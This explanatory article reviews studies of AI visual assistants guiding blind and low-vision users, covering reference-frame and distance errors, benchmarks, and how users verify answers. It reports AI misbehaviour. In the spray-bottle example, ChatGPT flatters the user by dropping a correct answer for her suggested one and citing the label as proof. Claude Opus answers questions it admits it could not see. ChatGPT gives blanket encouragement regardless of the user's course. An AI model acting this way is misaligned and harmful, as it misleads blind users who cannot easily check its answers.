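The clearest success involved a woman with some sight in one eye who was looking for the entrance to a building. ChatGPT first told her it should be straight ahead, past a seating area, and looked like glass doors. She said she couldn't necessarily see glass doors and asked for another landmark. ChatGPT told her to head for a bright area, where the doors were. She walked towards the light, listening for people coming in, and reached the entrance. She could perceive the bright area herself, so she could tell as she walked whether she was still on course. The same instruction would not have helped someone with no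 light perception.

This way of working also limits the damage from a wrong answer. If an assistant reports a clear path but the cane hits a chair, the person can trust the cane. A blind man who used his own hearing to supplement ChatGPT's answers described such tools as aids that would never replace "good old-fashioned human mobility skills". Others were less willing to use it. One woman said she would not use it in its current state, and another said she would always put her safety above convenience. They all had researchers beside them who could step in, so the study doesn't show how well combining an assistant with mobility skills would work for a person travelling alone.

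### Glasses and newer assistants

Camera glasses leave both hands free and point where the wearer faces, but there is little evidence yet about how well their AI supports travel. Three of the 11 people who tried StreetReaderAI wore Meta's AI glasses, but they told Froehlich and colleagues that they rarely used the camera with AI and mostly used the glasses as headphones for their screen readers. In the shelf test by Sridhar and colleagues, Meta's glasses were the least successful of the three tools, even though participants didn't have to walk to find the shelf.

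*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, reports a better result for LifeInsight, a system that answers visual questions about everyday situations. Thirteen blind and low-vision people each tried six structured scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts (81%) succeeded. This is encouraging for questions with a definite goal, but a failure rate of nearly one in five would be far too high for instructions about crossing a road.

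Blind travellers have also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Meta's glasses for navigation. According to a summary by A11y Paradise, the models worked from sampled frames rather than continuous video, gave hallucinated answers with high confidence and offered no feedback to help users point the camera. Sampling matters more when the user is moving. If a model sampled one frame per second, a walker would cover more than a metre between frames, and a cyclist at 5 metres per second would cover five.

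Google's Guided Vision now addresses two of the complaints about live video by helping users aim the phone and, as Keverenge reports, describing the surroundings in real time. However, no published trial seems to have tested it on people walking an unfamiliar route, and Google tells users not to navigate with it.

Users have also complained about slow responses. *Touvigation* (2026) reports interviews with eight blind and low-vision people, in their teens to early thirties, who used AI visual assistance in their daily lives. They described five difficulties in unfamiliar indoor spaces, including delayed feedback while moving. The interviews were in Mandarin, and participants were recruited through the Chinese social media site RedNote, so these difficulties are not confined to English speakers.

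Directions that arrive on time can still be unusable. One model-written instruction in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) told the walker to turn slightly right "in the 9 o'clock direction" and continue for about ten steps, but nine o'clock is directly to the walker's left.

### How does a human helper compare?

In remote sighted assistance, the human helper also sees only what the phone's camera shows, but can ask the user to turn round and show what is behind them. The camera's limited view therefore can't fully explain why ChatGPT described a staircase that didn't exist.

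Chang and colleagues use earlier research on professional remote assistants to show what AI assistants lack. The professionals describe new surroundings without being asked and say when they are less sure of an unfamiliar environment. They also learn over time how much each user can see and what that user likes to be told, so they have less need to ask a blind person to look for a sign.

Human help also has drawbacks. Even trained people find it hard to describe a changing scene quickly enough. Chang and colleagues report that Aira costs $65 a month and that a Be My Eyes volunteer may not always be available. A video call also lets a stranger see the user's surroundings. One participant found that ChatGPT had none of the delays or glitches she knew from remote sighted assistance, but a quick reply was little use to her when it gave the wrong location for a staircase.

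No published study seems to have had the same blind people walk comparable routes with a current AI assistant and with a remote human helper, so the size of the gap is unknown. People also don't always have a human helper available. When Froehlich and colleagues asked participants how they would otherwise find out what a place looked like, some said they would bring someone along or call Aira, but one man said he wouldn't find out.

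## Why do answers about direction and distance go wrong?

An answer such as "the door is at one o'clock, five metres away" depends on facts that a photo often doesn't contain, including which way the user is facing and the door's actual size. If the door is outside the picture, the assistant also has to rely on an earlier view or guess. It can therefore send someone the wrong way even when it recognises every object correctly.

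### Which way is one o'clock?

A reference frame is the standpoint from which someone measures "left", "ahead" or "two o'clock". It can be the image, the user's body or another object. In clock directions, each hour is 30 degrees. The image is the easiest frame for a model that receives only a photo, with 12 o'clock at the centre of the picture. But a blind person about to start walking needs directions measured from their body, with 12 o'clock straight ahead of their chest.

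Suppose a woman is facing straight down a corridor, but her phone points 60 degrees to her left. In the photo, a door appears 30 degrees to the right of the centre. Counting right as positive and left as negative:

direction from the body = direction of the phone from the body + direction in the image = −60° + 30° = −30°

The door is at one o'clock in the image frame but at eleven o'clock relative to her body. If the door is five metres away and she walks five metres towards her own one o'clock, she will still be five metres from it, because her starting point, the door and the place where she stops form an equilateral triangle.

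The model can estimate the 30 degrees from the picture, but normally not the 60. Its estimate of the 30 also depends on the lens. With a lens that takes in 70 degrees, an object 30 degrees off centre appears about four-fifths of the way from the centre to the edge of the picture. With a 120-degree lens, it appears a third of the way. A model that assumes the wrong lens will get this angle wrong, regardless of how the user's body is positioned.

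Camera glasses reduce the problem, but people turn their heads without turning their feet, for instance to listen to traffic. An answer based on the glasses' picture then gives the direction relative to the way the head is facing, not the feet.

The frame of reference can also change partway through an instruction. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* includes a sample answer, written for models to imitate, that tells the user to turn left to 10 o'clock, walk three to five steps, and then turn left again to 11 o'clock. The second direction could be relative to the user's original heading, which would leave them facing 30 degrees left of it, or to their new heading, which would leave them facing 90 degrees left of the original.

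Directions given relative to another object cause similar confusion. "To the left of the sofa" could mean the left side for someone facing the sofa or for someone sitting on it, and these are opposite sides.

### Distance without a known scale

A single photo doesn't determine an object's size or distance. In a simple camera, the height of an object in the picture is h = f × H / D, where H is its real height, D is its distance, and f depends on the lens. Doubling both H and D leaves h unchanged, so a two-metre door four metres away looks as tall as a one-metre cupboard door two metres away. To calculate the door's distance, D = f × H / h, the model has to estimate H from what it learned about doors in training.

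An error in an object's estimated size causes a proportional error in its estimated distance. If a lobby has doors 2.4 metres high and the model uses the more usual 2 metres, it will estimate that a door six metres away is five metres away. The model can also estimate distance from the point where the door meets the floor, but only if it has the height at which the user is holding the phone. Comparing video frames from different positions reveals the shape of a room, but the software still needs the distance the phone moved, or the size of something in view, to convert that shape into metres.

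Giving a distance in steps adds another unknown, the length of the person's step. Five metres is about seven steps at 70 centimetres each, or ten at 50 centimetres for someone feeling their way.

In the pilot study for *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, blind and low-vision participants nevertheless preferred specific directions, and distances in metres or steps, to general warnings such as "watch out for cars". An assistant that follows this preference will give more numbers, which can make its answers sound more certain than the picture justifies.

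### Views that are missing or forgotten

A 70-degree lens shows less than a fifth of the circle around the user. To locate anything outside that view, the assistant has to ask the user to turn, rely on an earlier view, or guess.

Earlier views are not always available, because each image takes up part of the limited input that a model can process at once, and a system handling a long video has to drop or compress some frames. Once the frame showing the lift is gone, the model may have only what someone said about the lift at the time. Even if the frame remains, the answer can be wrong if the system loses track of the user's turns. If it misjudges each of six turns by ten degrees in the same direction, it will be off by 60 degrees, or two hours on a clock face.

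When a model has no view to rely on, it can still give a plausible answer based on typical layouts, as ChatGPT did when it placed a lift behind a wooden door. These guesses are often right, since lifts tend to be near stairs. *Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such guessing makes indoor tests too easy, because a model that spots a refrigerator can infer that a kitchen is nearby without working out any geometry.

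### Tests aimed at blind users

In the Cornell diaries from late 2024, GPT-4o gave at least partly false answers to 31.8% of location questions. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had so few of these questions that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 53%. The app sent GPT-4o only the photo and the conversation, so the model had no information about which way participants were facing unless they mentioned it.

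Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance*, tested a simpler skill. They showed models photos of two chairs and asked which was closer. They also flipped two of the photos, so that the nearer chair moved from one side to the other while everything else stayed the same. A model that judges distance properly should do equally well on both versions. The models were already old when the paper appeared, and each answered 100 times per photo. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for these four pictures:

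| Model | Nearer chair on the left | Nearer chair on the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4V | 89% | 37% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.5% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.5% | 82% |

GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the left, and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the right. The paper's text gives lower figures for Gemini on the right than its table does, but the bias is in the same direction in both. A hundred answers per photo measure how consistent a model is, but we can infer little about other rooms from four photos of two scenes. GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on these photos but gave wrong corrections about two-thirds of the time on the mock supermarket shelf, so its high score doesn't show that it handles directions reliably.

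Some correct answers were also useless to a blind person. When the chairs had different colours, the models often identified the nearer one by its colour, as in "the orange chair". GPT-4o did this too. The colour doesn't tell someone who can't see it whether to go left or right.

Li and colleagues then asked five of the models to guide a user to an empty chair in 13 classroom and office scenes. Two graduate students judged 390 answers per model. GPT-4o picked the right chair in 81% of them, gave a good route in 92% and handled obstacles correctly in 84%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85%, 87% and 82% on the same measures, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a good route only 13% of the time. Claude's strong result is odd because it did worst on the two-chair test. Perhaps judging which chair is nearer is a poor predictor of how well a model gives directions, or perhaps the routes, which nobody walked, were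 easier to describe than to follow.

*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* also used sighted annotators. The 25 annotators compared written guidance with street and indoor photos and rated it from 1 to 5 on several points, including the accuracy of its directions and distances. Three open models, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL and InternLM-XComposer2, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o mini then refined them. The researchers found that the models struggled to give precise directions and distances consistently, even though the annotators considered most answers entirely safe and possible to act on. A sighted reader who can see the door in the photo may accept "three steps" when the real distance is six, but a blind person following that instruction would stop halfway.

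In *VLAN* (November 2026), Hu, Zheng and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They reconstructed real places from video, added obstacles such as traffic cones and barriers, and asked models for instructions suited to different users, including blind people, wheelchair users and robots. Instructions for a blind person had to give distances in steps and directions as clock positions, explain the risk, avoid visual cues, and tell the person not to proceed if the route was blocked. An answer counted as successful only if it met every requirement.

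Seven small open models took the full test of 1,931 routes. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, succeeded on 43.6% of them for blind users, and the worst on 11.8%. On a sample of 200 routes, GPT-4o succeeded on 42.5% and Google's Gemini 3.6 on 51.5%.

The prompt in *VLAN* already gave the models the distance to the goal in steps, the clock directions of the goal and the obstacle, and hints about the risk and the side on which to pass. *VLAN* therefore mostly measures whether a model can turn correct information into a complete, usable instruction, and Gemini 3.6 failed to do this nearly half the time. Molmo2-8B's instructions were on average the closest in content to the reference instructions, with a similarity of 0.78 out of 1, but only 13.1% of them met all the requirements. An instruction can thus be very similar to a good one and still contain a wrong number or leave out a warning. Strict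 scoring may also have rejected some instructions that a person could have followed.

### What current models can work out

None of these tests measures how well the strongest recent models find their own evidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Seeking in Space* with ActSpace-Bench, a set of 994 questions about 72 real indoor spaces, released in November 2026. They used photos from existing 3D scans, so they could calculate the right answers from the measured positions of objects.

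The model starts with one photo and several questions. The photo doesn't show most of the objects it needs, so it has to explore. In each step it can move about 30 centimetres or turn about 45 degrees. It then receives a real photo from the new position and exact measurements of how far it has moved and turned since the start. After at most 40 steps, it has to answer all the questions together. It keeps the starting photo, the eight most recent ones and a written record of its moves.

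Distance questions cover how many metres apart two objects are, or which object is nearest or farthest. Direction questions cover where something is relative to the starting position, or relative to a person standing at one object and facing another. For a few questions, the researchers removed every photo of the relevant object, so the model should reply that it cannot determine the answer.

The main results cover 962 questions, because seven of the explorations would have needed more than 40 steps to find everything. These are the scores out of 100 for two of the 23 models:

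| What the model received | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No photos | 44.1 | 42.1 |
| A random walk, with only the starting photo and last eight views | 61.7 | 43.2 |
| The same random walk, with every view | 70.1 | 61.8 |
| Views it gathered itself | 74.0 | 68.7 |
| Only the essential views, unordered and without positions | 75.2 | 83.1 |
| An ideal route past all the evidence, with positions | 85.6 | 89.7 |

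People scored 82.5 on 196 of the questions when given only the essential views. With the same kind of views, Sol did about as well and Opus did worse. Both models scored higher than people on the ideal route, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because people answered only some of the questions and weren't given the views' order or positions. Good views matter a great deal, since Opus lost 11.6 points and Sol lost 21 when they had to gather their own.

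The two random-walk rows isolate the effect of memory because the route is the same in both. Dropping the older photos lowered Sol's score by 18.6 points and Opus's by 8.4. GPT-6.1 Terra, a related OpenAI model, retained even less when it explored for itself. When Liu and colleagues asked it where objects were, it could give a position for 91% of those still in its photos but only 15% of those no longer in them. Its typical error also grew from 0.4 to 1.4 metres. It still had the written record of its moves but evidently hadn't used it to keep track of the objects.

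Other models missed evidence because they stopped looking too soon. In one room, Claude Haiku 5.5 turned around near its starting point, never faced the cabinet in the question, and answered after 12 steps. In the same room, Claude Sonnet 5.5 turned left and had the cabinet in view after one step.

Without the photos, Opus scored 44.1 points on these questions, compared with 28 for random guessing. The researchers had removed questions until a simple program could hardly beat chance from the wording alone, so much of the extra 16 points probably comes from general knowledge of how rooms and furniture are typically laid out.

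### Why the score rewards guessing

ActSpace-Bench combines correct answers and correct refusals in one formula:

S = (1 − u) × AR × Sel + u × Rej

Here u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, and AR is the share of answerable questions that the model attempts. Sel is its average score on those attempts, and Rej is the share of unanswerable questions that it correctly declines. With 63 unanswerable questions out of 962, u is about 6.6%. When Opus gathered its own views, it attempted every answerable question, averaged 79.2% on them, and declined none of the unanswerable ones:

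S = (1 − 0.066) × 1.00 × 0.792 + 0.066 × 0 = 0.740

Opus got the highest score of all 23 models even though it failed all 63 questions that tested whether it would admit that evidence was missing. If it had declined to answer them, its score would have risen only to about 80.6.

Suppose a model can only guess at random among four directions. If it guesses, it has a one-in-four chance of a point when the question is answerable, for an average of 0.934 × 0.25 = 0.23 points. If it declines, it gets a point only when the question is unanswerable, for an average of 0.066 points. Guessing therefore scores more than three times as high on average. Declining has the higher expected score only if the model estimates more than a 20% chance that the question is unanswerable, for example after a long search that failed to find the object.

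In 37.4% of its explorations, Opus noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. One note read "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". The models' instructions allowed them to reply that they couldn't determine an answer, but even on the ideal route, where only the removed objects were missing, Opus declined just 9 of the 63 unanswerable questions.

Looking at each part of the formula separately gives a different picture of the models:

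| Model | Overall score | Answerable questions attempted | Average score on attempts | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 100% | 79.2 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 87.4% | 81.5 | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2 | 95.3% | 67.5 | 15.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 60.8% | 87.1 | 84.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2 | 79.2% | 56.7 | 50.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 72.4% | 55.3 | 44.4% |

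Terra scored nearly 19 points lower than Opus overall, but its answers were more reliable. If we count only the answers each model gave, including those to unanswerable questions, Terra averaged about 86 points out of 100 and Opus 74. A blind person who can't check the answers might well prefer Terra, though it replied "I can't tell" to nearly four in ten questions that had an answer. Terra's average is also higher because it skipped questions it would have found hard.

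A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model can detect when it has missed evidence. The open model GLM-4.6V declined 60% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 33% for Sol. But it also declined about 30% of the answerable questions, both when the evidence was in view and when it had never found it. Kimi-VL and Cambrian-S declined answerable questions more often when the evidence was in view than when they had never found it.

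### Errors that remain with good views

Better views don't remove every error in distance. Twenty of the 23 models tended to underestimate, and even on the ideal route, the typical estimate from Opus and Sol was about 5% too short. That bias is small, equal to 30 centimetres in six metres, but some individual estimates were much further off. On the ideal route, 16% of Opus's estimates and 11% of Sol's were off by more than a quarter of the true distance. When Opus explored for itself, about 30% were.

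People aren't very good at estimating distances either. The benchmark gives partial credit for estimates, so an answer of three metres when the true distance is four earns half credit. People averaged 65 points out of 100 on these questions but got 98.1% right when they only had to compare distances. Opus, using views it had gathered itself, scored 54 points on estimates and 87.5% on comparisons. The two types of question are scored differently, but an assistant is probably more likely to be right when it says that the chair is nearer than the table than when it says that the chair is 2.4 metres away.

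Reference-frame errors also persist, although the best models make few of them with good views. On the ideal route, Opus got 4% of direction questions wrong and Sol 3%. When somewhat weaker models made mistakes on that route, they usually swapped either left and right or front and back, but not both. This was true of 91% of GPT-6 Luna's errors and 83% of Claude Sonnet's. These models had apparently found the object but hadn't converted its position correctly into the frame the question required.

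Terra made this mistake with a cutting board, much as in the example of the phone and the door. The board was behind and to the right of the starting position. When Terra had it in view, the camera was facing almost backwards, so the board appeared on the left of the picture. Terra answered that it was behind and to the left. It had received its exact heading with every photo, but took the side directly from the image.

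In another room, Sol had to locate a fireplace that was behind it at the start. After it turned 165 degrees to the right, the fireplace filled the picture, and Sol correctly placed it behind and to the right of its starting position. So current models can do the conversion when the angle is available, but they don't always do it.

Judging direction from another person's viewpoint is harder for the models. Liu and colleagues asked some of these questions in pairs, first for someone standing at one object and facing another, and then for someone standing at the second object and facing the first. Something on the left in the first question should be on the right in the second. When the models explored on their own, Opus gave contradictory answers in 15% of these pairs and Sol in 18%, although neither model's comparisons of two distances ever contradicted its own estimates. A blind person could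 encounter this problem when asking where the salt is from the viewpoint of a guest across the table.

### From scanned rooms to a real walk

ActSpace-Bench measures weaknesses that would probably affect a walking user too. If a model loses track of an object once its photo is gone, copies "left" from the picture, or guesses about things it hasn't seen, there is no obvious reason these errors would stop when a blind person is holding the camera.

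The high scores on the ideal route are less likely to carry over to real use. The scenes are indoors and static, so nobody walks through the room or opens a door while the model is processing. Blind people didn't film them, and the researchers chose sharp frames and turned them upright. They also left out objects that appeared more than once in a scene, so no model had to work out which of several doors the user meant.

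The directions are also coarse. The answer to a direction question is one of four quarters, such as front-left, and the researchers dropped any object within 20 degrees of a boundary. Each quarter covers 90 degrees, or three hours on a clock face, which is enough to tell someone which way to turn but not to guide them to a door handle.

ActSpace-Bench gives the model the distance the camera has moved, to the nearest 10 centimetres, and its heading, to the nearest five degrees. An ordinary photo app doesn't give the model the distance moved, and even knowing the phone's heading would not reveal which way the user's body is facing. The benchmark's distance questions are all about the gap between two objects, so no result shows how accurately Opus or Sol would answer "How far am I from the door?"

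The proprietary models also had more time than an assistant that has to reply within a second or two. They ran at a high reasoning setting and could take up to 40 steps before answering. When the researchers lowered the setting to medium, Terra's score barely changed, but Claude Haiku's fell by five points, mostly because it explored less. An assistant that has to reply quickly could lose accuracy in the same way.

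A blind user can also make the task easier than the benchmark does. They can hold the phone against their chest so that directions in the image match directions from their body, touch the table to learn where it is, or tell the assistant that they have just turned round. A person and an assistant working together may therefore do better than the benchmark scores.

Outdoor results are much worse, though they come from a less powerful model. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 15 parts of a university campus in 3D from video and gave models a picture of a place to find 5 to 25 metres away. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the eight models by most measures, stopped within five metres of the place in 49.6% of 1,500 attempts, and within 2.5 metres in 25.7%. Its routes averaged 39 metres. It came within five metres at some point in 67.7% of attempts, but in roughly a quarter of those it didn't stop there.

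## How do blind users find out that an answer is wrong?

A sighted person who is told that a door is at one o'clock can look and see that it isn't. A blind person has to check another way, such as walking there, touching something or asking someone. This usually takes longer, and sometimes there is nothing nearby to check the answer against. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) calls this difference a "verification asymmetry" and argues that it gets worse when a system explains its answers visually, for example with a heatmap showing which parts of a photo affected the result.

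### Errors that give themselves away

In 2023, Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people about how they check AI descriptions. One had low vision, and the rest were totally blind or could perceive only light. Only seven used Be My AI, so most of the participants' accounts are about older software. The researchers also asked them to send in examples of answers they felt confident, unsure or doubtful about. This is a good way to learn how people catch errors, but it can't reveal the errors that nobody caught.

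Blind users detected some wrong answers by touch. One app described a package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but the man holding it could feel the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. Another person was told that a dress shirt was light blue but recognised it by its material as the lavender one. A third could tell beans from corn or tomatoes by shaking the can. Smelling a bottle would show whether it contains oregano or chilli-lime seasoning.

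Users caught other errors through common sense or what they already knew. An app identified one woman's cat as a rattlesnake. Be My AI listed tequila brands that a regular customer knew the bar didn't sell. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a participant used knowledge of the subject to catch an error in a measurement task, without any warning of uncertainty from the system.

These checks work best when the answer misidentifies the object, and rarely help when only a detail is wrong, such as a dose, an expiry date, a stain on a shirt or which of two identical cans contains the diet drink. For example, the man whose friend saw mould on his cheese had been told there was none, and nothing in that answer would have made him suspicious.

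It is also easier to confirm by touch that something exists than that it doesn't. Padma Reddy and colleagues found that AI instructions described a lock between two parts, and a click to listen for, when neither existed. Participants kept searching because they couldn't tell whether the lock was missing or they just hadn't found it yet. They had less trouble with instructions that belonged to a different step, which they usually noticed and fixed by asking again.

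An odd answer can also be true. Be My AI told one school employee that there was a vending machine in the staff room. This seemed wrong, because none of the other schools they had worked in had one, but a colleague confirmed it.

### How people check

The simplest check is to take another photo. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One of them usually takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer if it is "bottle" three times. A new photo can correct an error caused by glare or blur, but it is less useful when the model can't recognize the object. A model that mistakes a liquid level indicator for a measuring cup may do so from every angle.

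People may also retake photos because they blame themselves for the error. In *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (Adnin and Das, 2024), 19 blind people described how they used tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI. When a description was wrong, they all first blamed a poor photo or an object that was hard to make out. For example, Be My AI named the wrong hand when describing a man holding a white cane in a sample photo supplied by the researchers. One woman wondered whether the photo had been flipped during uploading, but it hadn't been. Photo quality does matter a great deal, as the product tests with VizWiz photos showed, but a user who can't see the photo can't tell whether the photo or the model caused the error. A user who assumes it was the photo may take many more pictures even though the model will keep getting it wrong.

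Comparing apps gives mixed results. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues photographed a room with two apps, and one reported a clock while the other reported a hat. This showed that at least one app was unreliable, but not which. Another person doubted the order in which Be My AI listed the buttons on a grill, but couldn't check it with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of text. Apps that run on the same or closely related models can also agree on a wrong answer. Be My AI and ChatGPT both use OpenAI models, so they may well make the same mistake.

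It is better to compare the answer with a different kind of evidence. One person told Sakib and colleagues that they scan a can's barcode first, then check whether the AI also describes the can as beans. A school employee used Be My AI to read the extension number of their office phone so they could give it to their family. They called the number to see if their phone would ring, but reached the school counsellor instead. The call was a good check because its result didn't depend on a camera or model.

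Asking a sighted person is often the only way to check a colour, a stain or a number. People in the 2023 interviews did this deliberately for important matters and casually for minor ones. One would check the colour of their own shirt by asking the driver who picked them up. Another tested an app with a sighted partner and learned that it read colourful packaging badly, which helped them judge its answers when the partner wasn't there. But people are often especially reluctant to show anyone the papers that most need checking, such as medical letters and bank statements.

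### What decides whether people check?

Checking every answer would take away much of the benefit of having an assistant. Adnin and Das, who carried out their interviews between January and March 2024, identified four factors that affect the decision:

- **Context:** people check more when the answer is for medical, financial, professional or public use than when it is for private use.
- **Stakes:** within one context, some details matter more than others. On a food label, an allergen matters more than how much seasoning to add.
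- **Checkability:** people are less likely to check when doing so is difficult, for instance when no sighted person is around.
- **Believability:** people often skip the check if nothing in the answer seems "fishy".

These factors can conflict. A user may check a believable answer about medicine because the stakes are high, or leave a slightly odd description unchecked because nobody is available to ask.

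Believability is the weakest of the four guides. Users can catch the rattlesnake error this way but not the wrong dose, and they may doubt the wrong detail. In the sample photo with the white cane, Be My AI described the man's dog as a Rottweiler and a guide dog. Three participants doubted the breed because Rottweilers are seldom guide dogs. Adnin and Das list two other errors: the description put the cane and leash in the wrong hands, which a listener could not detect from general knowledge, and it called the dog a guide dog although nothing in the photo showed that it was one.

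More detail also makes an answer more believable. Some participants were sceptical of ChatGPT's factual answers but tended to trust Be My AI's picture descriptions, partly because these seemed "detailed enough". They also valued not having to ask a sighted person. A long description gives the listener more chances to notice something odd, but its correct details can make the wrong ones more convincing.

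Misunderstanding how the tools work can have a similar effect. Most participants thought that chatbots looked up their answers on the internet or in a huge database. Some believed this even of ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the internet. One said that if ChatGPT didn't know something, "it ain't there". Only four described these tools as producing likely words, and they had programming experience or partners who worked in technology. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers will expect an answer to be outdated or missing, but has less reason to expect an invented one.

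### How many errors do people catch?

People can't report errors they didn't notice, so interviews can't answer this question. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured error detection in an experiment with 12 people aged 32 to 70. Eight were totally blind or could perceive only light, and the other four were legally blind with some usable sight.

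The researchers delivered 15 groceries to each participant's home and told the participant what they were. The groceries included Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of sparkling water, dill and oregano, and several bags of crisps. Participants then picked up one item at a time, photographed it with an iPhone app called URCam, and heard a label such as "diet coke". They had to say whether the label was right and how certain they were. They went through all the items twice, in a different order the second time, for a total of 30 trials.

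URCam was not a language model. It ran an older image classifier, InceptionV3, which the researchers had trained further on 3,375 photos of these products taken by blind people. It could only choose from the 15 labels or say "Don't know", in which case the participant tried again until it produced a label. About 24% of the labels were wrong. On average, each participant's trials turned out like this:

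| | Participant accepted the label | Participant rejected the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label was correct | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Label was wrong | 3.7 | 3.2 |

(The averages add up to 29.5 instead of 30, so a few trials seem to be missing from the paper's count.)

Participants caught 49% of the errors on average. Their checking still helped, since about 14% of the labels they accepted were wrong, compared with 24% of all the labels. When they rejected a label, they were right about four times out of five.

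Their certainty was much less useful. They felt certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a correct label, and in 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. These figures imply that about 14% of the labels they accepted with certainty were wrong, almost the same share as among all accepted labels. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors had been hard to identify.

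Practice didn't help participants catch more errors. They found 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, which isn't a significant difference, but their average decision time fell from 6.8 seconds to 4.2. They also became less certain, mainly because the app had given the same item different labels. One woman only noticed a mistake when the app labeled both cans of sparkling water as apricot. As with the clock and the hat, the contradiction showed that something was wrong but not which label was right.

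People might catch either more or fewer errors in daily life. The participants knew to look for errors, and most people are probably less alert when putting away their shopping. In interviews before the experiment, Hong and Kacorri asked about each assistive app a person used, and in nine of 20 cases the person never checked its results. "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," one man said. On the other hand, people know what is in their own kitchens, whereas the researchers supplied these groceries and included pairs that feel alike.

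The 49% shouldn't be applied to Be My AI or Gemini, which make different mistakes and produce whole descriptions instead of one of 15 labels. No comparable experiment seems to have measured how many errors blind people catch when using a current multimodal model. The finding most likely to carry over is that people can feel certain about a wrong answer and find the task easy, because they rarely learn about the errors they miss.

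### Why "Are you sure?" is a poor check

Users can check a conversational assistant's answer by questioning it, which older apps didn't allow. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues liked being able to ask, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" The assistant apologised and said that on a closer look the shirt was maroon. The researchers present this as a way for users to challenge an answer and correct mistakes, but the exchange doesn't show whether the shirt was in fact maroon.

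Chang and colleagues recorded a case in which a follow-up question led ChatGPT to change a correct answer to a wrong one. A blind woman held two spray bottles, both scented with ruby grapefruit, in front of ChatGPT's live video feature, which identified them correctly. When she asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it replied that if the label said peppermint citrus, "then it's definitely that."

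She then asked what the label said, a better question because it didn't suggest an answer. But her earlier suggestion was already part of the conversation. ChatGPT told her the spray was 99.9% effective against germs and the scent was definitely peppermint citrus. She asked again if it was sure, and it said yes and explained that the name was usually printed on the front. Finally, she asked where ruby grapefruit had come from. ChatGPT apologised for misspeaking and thanked her for catching the mistake.

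This is a particularly harmful form of sycophancy. ChatGPT abandoned the right answer and then cited the label as evidence for the wrong one. If the woman had trusted the final answer, she would have been more confident than before she checked, because ChatGPT had answered her three follow-up questions consistently. She noticed the pattern and said that if she asked whether there were signs, ChatGPT assumed there were.

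Asking "Are you sure?" is only informative if an assistant changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose that an assistant's first answers are right 80% of the time. Let r be the chance that it backs down when it was right, and w the chance that it backs down when it was wrong. If it backs down, the chance that the first answer was right is:

0.8 × r / (0.8 × r + 0.2 × w)

Suppose an assistant's first answers are right 80% of the time and a user questions 100 of them. An assistant that looks again carefully might withdraw 10% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, which is 8 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A withdrawn answer then has about a 31% chance (8 / 26) of having been right, so the user should doubt it. If the assistant instead gives in 60% of the time whether it was right or wrong, that chance is still 80%. Its apology is then no evidence that the first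 answer was wrong, and a user who accepts the new answer will usually be swapping a right answer for a wrong one. These numbers are made up, because Chang and colleagues describe conversations and don't measure how often ChatGPT gave in. Their study also used the December 2024 version, so it doesn't show how easily a 2026 model would change its answer.

An assistant can still be wrong when it repeats its answer after being questioned. Be My AI described the white cane in one man's photo as a hiking pole. When he asked whether it was a hiking pole or a white cane, it again called it a hiking pole. He knew what he had been carrying, but if he hadn't, the repeated answer would have sounded like confirmation.

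Some of the people Adnin and Das interviewed started a new chat to see whether the answer changed. This is a better test because it removes the user's suggestion and the model's earlier answers, but the second answer isn't independent evidence, since the model and the photo are the same. In the earlier example of the blurred ibuprofen label, the wrong dose of 200 mg was twice as probable as the correct 100 mg. Suppose the user asks about the same photo in three new chats, and the model picks between the two doses at random according to those probabilities. All three answers will be "200" 8 times in 27 and "100" once in 27. In the other 18 cases, the answers will differ, which warns the user that the label may have been misread. But when all three agree, they will be wrong eight times out of nine. Many systems give the most probable answer more often than its probability, and would repeat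 "200" even more often.

Asking what an answer is based on can reveal more. When one man told Be My AI to prove that the dog in the sample photo was a guide dog, it replied that it had assumed this because of the white cane. A similar question had revealed that ChatGPT was guessing about the lift behind the wooden door. But a reply that cites evidence can be as wrong as the original answer, as the peppermint label shows.

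### Cheerful and confident

An encouraging tone makes errors harder to notice. In the live-video study, ChatGPT told participants things like "You're doing great! Keep going" whether or not they were on course. This sounded like feedback because a sighted guide would be watching and would stop saying it if the person went the wrong way.

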